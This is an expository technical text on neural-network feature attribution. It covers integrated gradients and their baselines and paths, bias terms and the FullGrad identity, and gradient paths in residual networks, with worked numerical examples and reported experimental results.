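Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, approach the axioms from the other direction and ask how much freedom they leave. They consider methods that are complete, linear and "sensitive", by which they mean the dummy axiom. For a twice continuously differentiable function, any such method gives scores of the form

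a(f) = (x − x′) ⊙ ∇f(x) + a(R)

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. With a zero baseline, the first term is input-times-gradient. R is the part of the function that its linear approximation at x leaves out, and a(R) is the method's attribution for that part.

The result follows from splitting f into a constant, a linear part and R. By linearity, the attributions for f are the sum of the attributions for these three parts. Under the dummy axiom, no feature gets credit for the constant, and only x₁ gets credit for a term such as 5x₁. Completeness fixes that credit at 5(x₁ − x′₁). All methods that satisfy the axioms therefore give the same attributions for the linear part and can differ only in their attributions for R.

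Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the length of the vector a(R) by LdM/2 when all features lie between 0 and 1. L limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly, d is the number of features, and M is the function's greatest curvature, measured by the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives. A linear function has M = 0, so every such method gives it the same scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive, because the axioms make every method a perturbation of input-times-gradient.

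For deep networks, the bound is too loose to support that conclusion. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but M grows without limit as the smoothing gets finer. The condition on L also excludes integrated gradients. The function 0.01 sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.01 in size, yet with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1) its integrated gradients scores are 100 and −100. No fixed L can cover such cases, because making the wave smaller and faster can raise the scores further.

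A direct calculation gives a more useful bound for integrated gradients. If the curvature is at most M, the average gradient along the line differs from the gradient at the input by at most M/2 times the distance between baseline and input. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the average gradient is (1.5, 1) and the gradient at the input is (3, 2), so integrated gradients gives (3, 3) and gradient times input gives (6, 6). The remainder is as large as the integrated gradients scores. It was also large in the image classifiers with biases in the previous section.

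### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a model recognizes a blackbird partly from one dark pixel. If the pixel's brightness is x, from 0 to 1, it adds 1 − x to the output. The pixel is black in the photograph, so x = 0 and it adds 1. With an all-black baseline, the pixel does not change between baseline and input, so its score is 0. With an all-white baseline, its brightness changes by −1 and the slope is −1, so its score is 1. Both scores satisfy completeness because each equals the change in the pixel's contribution from baseline to input, which stays at 1 with the black baseline and rises from 0 to 1 with the white one.

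Averaging the two attributions gives the pixel ½. In general, integrated gradients averaged over several baselines sum to f(x) minus the average output at those baselines. Pixels that match one baseline's color no longer automatically get zero attribution, but the analyst still has to choose which baselines to average.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. An image of a microscope, with tiny changes designed to fool the network, could score zero for "elephant", but attributions relative to it would partly reflect the altered microscope. For text, their baseline replaces each word's vector with a vector of zeros. No real word has this vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

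Experiments do not identify one best baseline. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues measured how well attribution scores separate pixels inside a human-annotated region from pixels outside it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Inception, an ImageNet classifier, integrated gradients scored 0.655 with a black baseline and 0.689 with the average of two random ones. For a model that detects diabetic eye disease, the same change lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.791.

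### Changing the integration path

Kapishnikov and colleagues also blame the straight line for some of the noise in image attributions. They found that the gradient along the line was often about ten times as large as the output's rate of change. Most of the gradient pointed in directions that did not affect the output along the line, but this part still gave positive and negative scores to background pixels. The sine function above is an extreme case, with scores of 100 and −100 for zero change in the output.

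Guided IG chooses its path to avoid large derivatives. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives toward the input. The path can stray far from the straight line, so Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested versions that return to it at evenly spaced anchor points.

The table shows their results for Inception and the eye disease model. In the confidence test, they revealed the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured how quickly the model's confidence recovered. Grad-CAM, included for comparison, uses gradients at an inner layer to score broad regions.

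| Method | Match with annotated regions, Inception | Confidence test, Inception | Match with annotated regions, eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.371 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.499 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.516 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.546 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.739 | 0.837 |

With 20 anchors, Guided IG beat integrated gradients in all three columns. Without anchors, it did worse on the eye disease model than an edge detector, which ignores the model. Grad-CAM did better than both path methods on Inception, so a better path does not make up for the difficulty of scoring individual pixels.

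A further experiment used closed loops that start at an image, pass through two random points and return. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that every pixel should score zero, because each loop cancels against its reverse when averaged over all possible loops. Across 10,000 loops on Inception, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a quarter of that for integrated gradients. However, Guided IG avoids large derivatives, so its scores may be smaller in general, which would reduce the squared error even if their pattern were no better.

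*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes both the path and the baseline. It alters the input by gradient descent until its representation in the network's second-to-last layer is close to that of a reference image from another class. The altered image becomes the baseline, and the descent steps, in reverse, become the integration path. The scores thus explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

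On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for matching annotated regions, against 0.536 for integrated gradients and 0.599 for Guided IG. In a deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.115 against 0.205 and 0.212. But expected gradients, which keeps the straight-line path and uses images from other classes as baselines, scored 0.116. The baseline may therefore account for most of the gain in the deletion test, although expected gradients scored only 0.666 for matching annotated regions. On faults in silicon wafers, IG² again beat integrated gradients in both tests but was slightly worse than DeepSHAP, which approximates the Shapley value.

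Both methods are complete, but they can violate other axioms. Linearity can fail because each model has its own path, so the scores for the average of two models may differ from the average of their scores. IG² also uses an inner layer to build its path. Zhuo and Ge prove implementation invariance only for networks that agree at that layer, so two networks with identical outputs can get different scores.

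### Numerical integration and the completeness gap

Software cannot usually calculate the integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at m points along the line:

aᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

For x₁x₂ on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), this sum gives each feature a score of 3(1 + 1/m). The scores total 6.3 with 20 steps and 6.02 with 300. The correct total is 6, so the completeness error falls from 5% to about 0.3%. Evaluating the gradient at the middle of each step gives exactly 6, because the derivatives change at a constant rate along the line. In a ReLU network, the derivatives jump whenever a unit switches on or off, so a line that crosses many such points needs more steps.

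Completeness makes this error easy to measure, because calculating f(x) − f(x′) takes only two evaluations of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing this difference with the sum of the scores and increasing m if the gap is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, but a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Networks with LayerNorm can be much harder to integrate (see the section on transformers). Guided IG can't evaluate the steps for one image in parallel, because each step depends on the one before.

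A small completeness gap does not guarantee that the individual scores are accurate, because their errors can cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the correct scores are 1 and −1. A single step, which uses only the gradient at the input, gives 2 and −2. Both pairs sum to zero, the true change in the output, so the gap is zero even though the single-step scores are twice the correct ones. Doubling the number of steps would reveal the error, because the scores would change to 1.5 and −1.5.

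## How much of the output belongs to the biases?

In a ReLU network, the biases account for exactly the part of the output that input-times-gradient leaves out. Srinivas and Fleuret built an attribution method on this fact by giving each bias its own score. But the biases' share depends on choices such as which input value is represented as zero. In networks with other activation functions, it also depends on what counts as a bias.

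### The full-gradient identity

A unit with a bias computes Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b. We can write the bias as b · 1 and treat the 1 as an extra input with weight b. Doing this for every bias gives a network with no biases but with extra inputs u₁, u₂, …, all equal to 1, which enter at various depths.

The enlarged network is positively homogeneous for the same reason as a bias-free one: doubling the features and the extra inputs together doubles every sum in every layer. Euler's theorem therefore gives

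f = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼ · ∂f/∂uⱼ

Each uⱼ affects the network only through the product bⱼuⱼ, so at uⱼ = 1 the derivative with respect to uⱼ is bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ. Substituting this gives the full-gradient identity:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The first sum is input-times-gradient and the second is bias-times-gradient. One backward pass supplies all the derivatives.

In the earlier example, 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₂) at (3, 1), the output is 3 but the input scores sum to 5. The output's derivative with respect to the bias is 2, so the bias of −1 contributes −2, which brings the total to 3. Doubling only the two features raises the output from 3 to 8. Doubling the bias as well, to −2, gives 6, twice the original output.

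A conference reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper pointed out that three earlier papers had already treated biases as inputs in this way. The reviewer thought the new idea was the extension to other activation functions, described below.

The identity and integrated gradients treat saturation differently. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the identity credits the whole output to the outer bias, whereas integrated gradients credit it all to x. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer the identity's attribution because it needs no baseline. However, it doesn't show the effect of x, since raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

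### Why one score per feature is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no list of D scores, one per feature, can have two properties that both seem reasonable.

Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the same units are active and the network computes a single linear function w·x + b. The first property, weak dependence, requires the scores in a region to depend only on w and b, so they are the same for every input in that region. The gradient satisfies this because it equals w throughout the region.

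The second property is completeness, in a looser sense than usual because scores that are constant across a region cannot sum to an output that varies across it. Srinivas and Fleuret call a map complete if some formula φ, the same for every network, recovers the output from the scores and the input together. For a linear model without a bias, the gradient is complete in this sense, because φ can multiply each derivative by its feature and add up the products. If φ could differ between networks, it could be the network itself, as another reviewer noted, and every map would be complete.

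The proof relies on counting parameters. The linear function in a region has D + 1 parameters (D weights and one bias), but the map has only D scores. Two different linear functions, w·x + b and w′·x + b′, must therefore have the same scores. Since φ depends only on the scores and the input, it must return the same output for both functions at every point of the region. But two linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which is a contradiction.

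For example, suppose there is one feature and the score is w + b. The functions 2x + 4 and 3x + 3 both score 6, but at x = 3 they output 10 and 12, so the score and the input don't determine the output.

The counting argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights and bias, an assumption Srinivas and Fleuret do not state. Without it, a score could encode two numbers by interleaving their decimal digits, and φ could separate them again. No one would want such a score as an explanation, so the gap does not matter in practice.

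The problem remains with a baseline if the input and baseline lie in different regions. The difference in output then depends on two sets of D weights and the difference between two biases, a total of 2D + 1 numbers, but the two maps contain only 2D scores. If both points lie in the same region, the biases cancel and the conflict disappears. It also disappears in bias-free networks, where b is zero in every region.

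The full gradient avoids the conflict by including a term for each bias as well as the D derivatives. All of these terms are constant within a region, and together with the input they determine the output exactly.

### Integrated gradients within one linear region

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. This function jumps from 4 at (1, 1) to 0 at (1.01, 0.99), so no ReLU network can compute it, and a reviewer asked for a continuous example. The following function is continuous and shows the same effect:

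f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The gradient is (1, 3) where the ReLU is inactive and (3, 1) where it is active. The points (4, 1) and (3, 1.9) are in the active region.

| Quantity | At (4, 1) | At (3, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 11 | 8.9 |
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Input-times-gradient | (12, 1) | (9, 1.9) |
| Bias-times-gradient | −2 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (9.33, 1.67) | (3.55, 5.35) |

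On the line from zero to (4, 1), the ReLU is active for the last two-thirds, so the average gradient is (7/3, 5/3). On the line to (3, 1.9), it is active only for the last eleventh, so the average gradient stays close to (1, 3). Integrated gradients therefore rank x₁ first at (4, 1) and x₂ first at (3, 1.9), although the network computes the same linear function at both points.

The reversal occurs because integrated gradients explain how the output rose from its value at the baseline, and for ten-elevenths of the way to (3, 1.9) it rose mostly because of x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret call this kind of reversal counterintuitive, and it is if the scores are supposed to show which feature the output is most sensitive to.

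Weak dependence has a drawback of its own, raised by the first reviewer, which is that explanations jump at the boundary between regions. Moving from (3, 1.99) to (3, 2.01) changes the output only from 8.99 to 9.03, but the input-times-gradient scores change from (9, 1.99) to (3, 6.03) and the bias term from −2 to 0. Integrated gradients barely change, from (3.06, 5.93) to (3, 6.03).

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues propose recovering weak dependence by choosing baselines from the input's own linear region, so that the gradient is constant along the whole path. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the biases cancel in this case. However, the scores explain only the change from a nearby point, and they are proportional to the gradient only if every feature differs from its baseline by the same amount. In practice, Yang and colleagues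 cannot find the true linear regions of an image classifier, so they group training images with similar outputs and draw baselines from the input's group.

### Biases that are not stored as biases

The identity holds only if it includes every constant that the network adds. Some of these constants are not stored as bias parameters, and Srinivas and Fleuret call those implicit biases. A function is FullGrad-complete if it satisfies the identity with its explicit biases alone.

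Batch normalization is the most common source of implicit biases in image networks. In a trained network it computes γ(z − μ)/s + β, where μ and s are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. This is a linear function of z with slope γ/s and offset β − γμ/s. If γ = 2, μ = 3, s = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the offset is −3.5, so an analyst who counted only β would get its size and sign wrong. Srinivas and Fleuret report that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones. Armenta merges each batch normalization layer into the layer before it, which turns the offset into an explicit bias.

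Smooth activation functions need a different treatment. Near a given z, the tangent to an activation function σ is a line with slope σ′(z). Multiplying the slope by z does not generally give σ(z), and the shortfall is the implicit bias:

b_σ = σ(z) − σ′(z) · z

An activation function's implicit bias is its output minus its slope times its input. For ReLU this is always zero. For the sigmoid function at z = 2, the output is 0.88 and the slope is 0.105, so the slope times the input gives 0.21 and the implicit bias is 0.67. The implicit bias is 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.91 at z = 4. Unlike a stored bias, it changes continuously with the input.

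Armenta describes an alternative that needs no implicit bias. It replaces the derivative with the ratio σ(z)/z, the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve. For the sigmoid at z = 2, the ratio is 0.44, and multiplying it by 2 gives the whole output of 0.88, which then passes to the unit's inputs. Both conventions are exact, but using the derivative assigns about three-quarters of this unit's output to the biases, while using the ratio assigns them none unless the unit has an explicit bias.

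The ratio can become very large when z is near zero. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives 3.01 and −3.00, so that z = 0.01 and the output is about 0.50. The ratio is about 50, and the two inputs get scores of about 151 and −151.

### Is completeness then only bookkeeping?

Srinivas and Fleuret write that anything the input gradient does not account for is an implicit bias, so the terms must add up to the output by definition. An obvious objection is that this makes completeness trivial. For any differentiable function, we can define the bias as

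f(x) − Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

and the identity will hold. For the product x₁x₂ at (3, 5), the output is 15 and the input scores total 30, so the "bias" is −15. But this function has no constant term, and its output is zero whenever either feature is zero. The −15 measures how far the function is from being linear, and calling it a bias explains nothing.

The methods that Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider, including integrated gradients, divide such a remainder among the features. The extended identity instead keeps it as a separate, named term.

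The objection does not affect the identity for ReLU networks with explicit biases. We know those biases before looking at the output, and the backward pass gives the output's derivative with respect to each one. The sum could have differed from the output, but the proof shows that it never does, so FullGrad-completeness is a substantive property of a function. An identity that includes an implicit bias for every smooth activation still helps find where in the network the shortfall arises, but the fact that its terms add up is not evidence that they explain anything.

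### How large is the biases' share?

In *Delving Deep into Interpreting Neural Nets with Piece-Wise Affine Representation* (2019), Chen, Saporta and colleagues measured the biases' share of the output in three ImageNet classifiers: VGG-19, VGG-19 with batch normalization, and ResNet-101. They ran 300 photographs through each network and divided the total bias term by the class score, so a ratio of 1 means that the feature scores sum to zero. In the early layers, the ratio ranged from roughly 0.6 to 1 and was larger in the two networks with batch normalization.

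The ratio was lower in layers closer to the output because Chen and colleagues treated each layer in turn as the input, and fewer biases come after the later layers. The same thing happens in the small example at (3, 1). The output of 3 is 5 from the inputs and −2 from the bias when counted from the features, but 2 + 1 with no bias term when counted from the two ReLU outputs, which both equal 1.

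A large bias does not imply robustness, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as a sign of robustness because the constant part of the output does not respond to small changes in the image. Robustness depends on the size of the gradient, and a large bias can coexist with a large gradient if their contributions to the output mostly cancel. For example, the function 101 − 100x has a bias of 101 and an output of 1 at x = 1, yet lowering x by 0.01 doubles the output.

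The biases' share also depends on how the data is stored. If f(x) = 2x + 4 and x = 3, the input contributes 6 and the bias 4. If someone subtracts 3 from the feature before it reaches the model and adjusts the bias to compensate, the model becomes 2x + 10 with x = 0, and the bias contributes all 10. Armenta notes that subtracting an average from every pixel, a routine step in image processing, shifts credit in the same way.

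The total bias term equals f(x) minus the sum of the input scores, so it stays the same if the network is rewritten without changing its function or its inputs, although the individual bias terms can change. One of Armenta's examples is ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1, which always equals x. At x = 3, its three biases contribute −1, 0 and 1, which add up to zero. A network that simply passes x through has no biases, so its total is also zero. The total can differ between equivalent networks only at inputs exactly on a boundary between regions, here x = 1, where the derivative depends on a software convention.

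In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) split every logit for each image into its gradient part, w·x, and its bias part, b. They then classified the image using only one of the two, to test how much each part contributes to correct classification.

| Dataset | Full network | Gradient part only | Bias part only | Trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% | 87.0% |
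| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 62.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% | 94.1% |

Biases alone can classify images, even though the stored biases are the same for every image, because the image determines which ReLUs are active and so which biases reach the output. The bias part of the output therefore carries information about the image and is not the output the network would produce without it.

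A different test is to remove the biases and run the network again. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set all biases to zero in more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers. Those with batch normalization stopped working, but five of the six without it lost less than 1% accuracy. Their new outputs were close to the original outputs multiplied by a constant below 1, which lowers confidence but usually leaves the top class the same.

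VGG-19 was one of the six, so by Chen and colleagues' accounting its biases have a substantial share of the score in the early layers. Yet the network classifies almost as well without them. Both results can hold because a bias's share of the output does not predict the effect of removing it. A bias-times-gradient score holds the rest of the network fixed, while deleting the biases changes every later unit and may switch some on or off.

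Grabska-Barwińska also reduced the biases of a ResNet-50 gradually to zero while training it to reproduce its original outputs. The network recovered more than 99% of its performance, so even with batch normalization the biases seem to be replaceable. (The section on changing the backward pass covers transformers, where the measured effect of biases is small.)

### Handing the bias back to the features

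Wang and colleagues divide the bias among the features instead of giving it a separate score. Their method, bias backpropagation, starts at the last layer and works back to the features. At each unit, it combines the bias credit passed back from later layers with the unit's own bias term, then splits the total among the unit's inputs. The features' final shares sum exactly to the bias part of the output.

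Wang and colleagues offer three rules for splitting the credit at each unit. The first treats a bias as compensation. If the bias is negative, the positive contributions to the unit were presumably too large, so the largest of them receives most of the bias. A softmax over the contributions sets the proportions. In the example at (3, 1), the first ReLU receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and a bias of −1, so the rule assigns 98% of the bias term to x₁.

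| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 6 | −1 | −2 |
| Bias divided equally | 5 | −2 | – |
| Bias backpropagation, first rule | 4.04 | −1.04 | – |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3 | 0 | – |

Every row sums to 3, and nothing in the network makes one way of dividing the bias more correct than another. On ImageNet, 55% to 59% of the pixels in the top tenth by bias attribution, depending on the rule for dividing the bias, were not in the gradient attribution. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the bias supplies complementary information, but a wrong rule would also highlight different pixels.

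### The FullGrad image map

A full gradient can have millions of terms, too many to inspect. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a single image, which they call FullGrad. This is possible because a convolutional layer has channels that each apply one small filter at every position of the image. A channel has a single bias, but the derivative of the output varies by position, so multiplying the bias by the derivative at each position gives a map with the same layout as the image.

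The method builds the final map in four steps:

1. It computes input-times-gradient for the pixels and bias-times-gradient for every channel of every convolutional layer.
2. It takes the absolute value of every entry.
3. It rescales each map so that its values run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image.
4. It adds all the maps together.

The entries of the final map do not sum to the output. They would if steps 2 and 3 were skipped and the biases of the fully connected layers were included. Suppose one channel contributes 6 and −2 at two positions and another contributes 0.003 and 0.001, for a total of 4.004. Taking absolute values gives (6, 2) and (0.003, 0.001), and rescaling turns both into (1, 0). The combined map is (2, 0), which no longer shows that the second position lowered the output or that the first channel mattered about a thousand times more. The map also omits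 the biases of the fully connected layers, because those layers have no spatial layout.

Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the map is only approximate. They kept the rescaling because it gave the sharpest images, and they describe it as letting each channel vote independently on which positions matter. Grabska-Barwińska points out that deeper layers usually have more channels and lower resolution, so the rescaling gives the coarse maps most of the influence.

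Keeping the signs would restore some of the lost information, but it can mislead in another way. The first reviewer gave the example y = 10 − ReLU(b − x). If b = 5 and x = 2, then y = 7, with 10 from the outer constant, 2 from x and −5 from b. Adding the −5 to the score at x's position would make that score −3, even though raising x raises y.

### The 2019 experiments

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the map in three ways. The first was a pixel-removal test on ImageNet, using a VGG-16 with batch normalization. Such tests normally remove the highest-scoring pixels first, but blackening scattered pixels creates sharp edges that confuse the network, and several methods did no better than random removal. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore blackened the lowest-scoring pixels and measured the relative change in the output for the top class, which should be small if the map is good. FullGrad produced the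 smallest change, ahead of Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. A third reviewer asked why this version would not create edges too. It does, and Srinivas and Fleuret claim only that it partly separates the effect of the edges from the effect of losing the pixels.

The second was the remove-and-retrain test, run with a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Averaged over three runs, FullGrad lowered accuracy the most, which is the best result on this test. But the test is known to favor blurry maps, and FullGrad's maps are built largely from enlarged low-resolution ones, so its lead may partly reflect their smoothness.

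The third test, digit flipping, checks whether the signs are right. The task is to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting the pixels that count most in favor of 8 and against 3. The change in log-odds measures how far the network's output shifts from 8 toward 3. Srinivas and Fleuret ran this test and another pixel-removal test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They omitted the rescaling step here and tried the map with and without absolute values.

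| Method | Digit flipping (higher is better) | Output change after removing 90% of pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 | 0.63 |

With absolute values, FullGrad was the worst of the four real methods at flipping digits. Keeping the signs made it the best, but it beat the plain gradient by only 1, with standard deviations of about 18. On the removal test, the absolute-value version beat the signed one, and integrated gradients beat both. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because MNIST's black background matches both the baseline and the color of removed pixels. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, keeping the signs and skipping the rescaling made FullGrad worse. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to choose the processing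 steps to suit the evaluation that matters to them, so the identity itself does not determine what the map should look like.

### Do the biases explain FullGrad's success?

Grabska-Barwińska tested whether FullGrad did well because it includes the biases or because it combines information from many layers. She replaced each layer's bias map with an activity map, which is the layer's outputs multiplied by their derivatives. Each activity map and the biases of the layers above it sum to the class score, so every layer has its own complete decomposition. The sum of several layers' activity maps is not complete, because it counts much of the same credit repeatedly.

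In her test, she removed the lowest-scoring pixels until the network's answer changed, then recorded how much of the image's signal was gone. To control for the general appearance of a method's maps, she repeated the test using maps the same method had made for other images.

In VGG-16, activity maps did better than bias maps at every layer. Combining the activity maps from only the top three layers outperformed FullGrad, although the version of FullGrad tested combined the biases by layer and not by channel. Including input-times-gradient, the only part of the identity that scores the pixels directly, made the combined map worse.

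She also compared the ordinary ResNet-50 with its retrained bias-free version. For a photograph of a gazelle, the ordinary network's class score was 18.3, but its activity maps had negative totals at many layers. In the bias-free network, every layer's map summed to exactly the class score, 20.2, and the signed maps matched the gazelle's position more closely. The unsigned maps hardly improved, and the best explanations she got from the bias-free network were no better than the best from the original. She concluded that FullGrad works well because it combines layers, and that an exact decomposition of the score is not essential.

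## Which paths carry the gradient in a residual network?

In the best-known measurement, on a 110-layer image classifier, nearly all of the gradient came from paths that pass through fewer than a third of the network's blocks. That measurement ignored cancellation between paths. Later work found one network whose paths largely cancel and another in which the longest path dominates. How the gradient is distributed across paths affects what attribution scores describe, but not whether they satisfy completeness.

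### Expanding the gradient into paths

If the input h of a residual block h + F(h) changes slightly, the skip passes the change on unaltered and the branch multiplies it by J, the matrix of the branch's partial derivatives (its Jacobian). The derivative of the block is therefore I + J, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. By the chain rule, the derivative of n blocks in a row is

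(I + Jₙ) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)

Multiplying this out means choosing either I or J from each bracket, which gives 2ⁿ terms. For two blocks, the result is I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. Each term is one computational path, and its length is the number of branches it passes through.

Suppose three residual blocks each act on a single number. If every branch has a slope of 0.5, each block multiplies the gradient by 1.5, and the three blocks together multiply it by 1.5³ = 3.375. If the slopes are −0.5 instead, each block multiplies the gradient by 0.5, and together they multiply it by 0.125.

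| Branches on the path | Number of paths | Combined contribution, slope 0.5 | Combined contribution, slope −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Total | 8 | 3.375 | 0.125 |

With a slope of −0.5, the path that takes every skip contributes eight times the total, and the other paths cancel most of it.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this view of a residual network as a collection of paths. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (Boughammoura, 2026) proves that the gradient is a sum over paths for any arrangement of skip connections. The proof stacks the gradients at all layers into one vector and represents the backward pass by a matrix B, whose entries give the derivatives along each direct connection between layers.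 Multiplying by Bᵏ follows every path made of k connections. Since every connection leads back toward the input, Bᵏ is zero once k reaches the number of layers, so the sum is finite. In a plain network, only one path leads back to each layer, so the sum has a single term. The proof assumes activation functions that are differentiable everywhere, which excludes ReLU, and it does not show how large each path's contribution is.

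The expansion is exact for the gradient but usually not for the output. After two blocks the output is y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)), and if f₂ is nonlinear, the last term usually does not split into one part for y₀ and another for f₁(y₀). It does split in a ReLU network without biases, because each branch's output then equals its Jacobian times its input. For example, with an input of 4 and branch slopes of 0.5, the three blocks output 13.5, and paths of length 0, 1, 2 and 3 contribute 4, 6, 3 and 0.5 respectively.

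For other networks, Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive a series. If a number λ multiplies every branch, an input z produces

z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + …

Later terms contain higher derivatives of the branches and no longer correspond to single paths. Dherin and Munn also use the series to explain why deep residual networks need normalization or small branches. If each branch has a slope of 0.5, for example, 54 blocks multiply the signal by about 3 billion. Scaling each branch by 1/54 reduces that factor to about 1.6, and scaling by 1/√54 reduces it to about 35. In their experiments, both scalings made deep networks trainable without normalization, and for n blocks, 1/√n gave better accuracy than 1/n.

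### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested whether a trained network depends on all its paths. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and classified small CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing one block's branch while keeping its skip eliminates half of the paths, but barely changed the error, except in the blocks that lower the image's resolution. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skips, removing any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

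Removing more branches raised the error gradually, from about 6% for the intact network to about 20% with 10 branches gone. Removing 10 branches leaves only one path in 1,024, but a much larger share of short paths survives than of long ones. About 8% of the paths through 11 branches remain, compared with 0.04% of the paths through 27.

Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, which creates paths that the network never used in training. The error again rose gradually as the order moved further from the original. They compare the network to an ensemble (a group of models that vote on the answer), which also gets worse gradually as it loses members. Dherin and Munn note that the comparison is inexact because the paths share weights. Removing a branch also changes the surviving paths, because it alters the input to every later block and therefore that block's Jacobian.

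### How much gradient each path length carries

Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. In a network with 54 blocks, paths pass through 27 branches on average, and more than 95% of them pass through 19 to 35.

To measure the gradient on a single path, Veit and colleagues ran a batch of training images forward through the whole trained network and picked k blocks at random. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient only through the branch in those k blocks and only through the skip in the others. They recorded the size of the gradient at the input, taking 1,000 measurements for each k.

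The gradient's size fell roughly exponentially with path length. They then multiplied the average size for each length by the number of paths of that length. By this calculation, almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Each branch contains two layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep.

The scalar example helps explain this range. If every branch has slope s, the total contribution of paths of length k is sᵏ times the number of such paths. The average path length, weighted by contribution, is then n · s/(1 + s). With n = 54 blocks and s = 0.25, that average is 10.8, and paths of length 5 to 17 contribute more than 95% of the total. The measurement therefore fits a network whose typical branch passes back about a quarter as much gradient as its skip.

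As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which makes the average path 11.5 branches long. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% error of a normally trained network. This is good evidence that a network can be trained well without the longest paths, but a normally trained network might still use them.

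Multiplying the average gradient size by the number of paths assumes that the gradients of all paths of the same length point in the same direction. In the three-block example, this method gives a total of 3.375 whether the slope is 0.5 or −0.5, although the true gradient is 27 times smaller in the second case. If the directions were unrelated, the combined gradient would grow only with the square root of the number of paths, and the dominant paths would be even shorter.

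### Evidence from later work

Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, derive the same fraction, s/(1 + s), from a physics model, but replace the slope s with a quantity β that grows with the network's width and the scale of its weights. At a common initialization, β is the probability that a ReLU is active, so if half are active, the dominant paths pass through a third of the layers. The theory predicts that these paths get longer as training increases the scale of the branches. In a 10-layer network, the scales learned by batch normalization did rise during training. The derivation relies on assumptions about the weights that they acknowledge do not hold in real networks.

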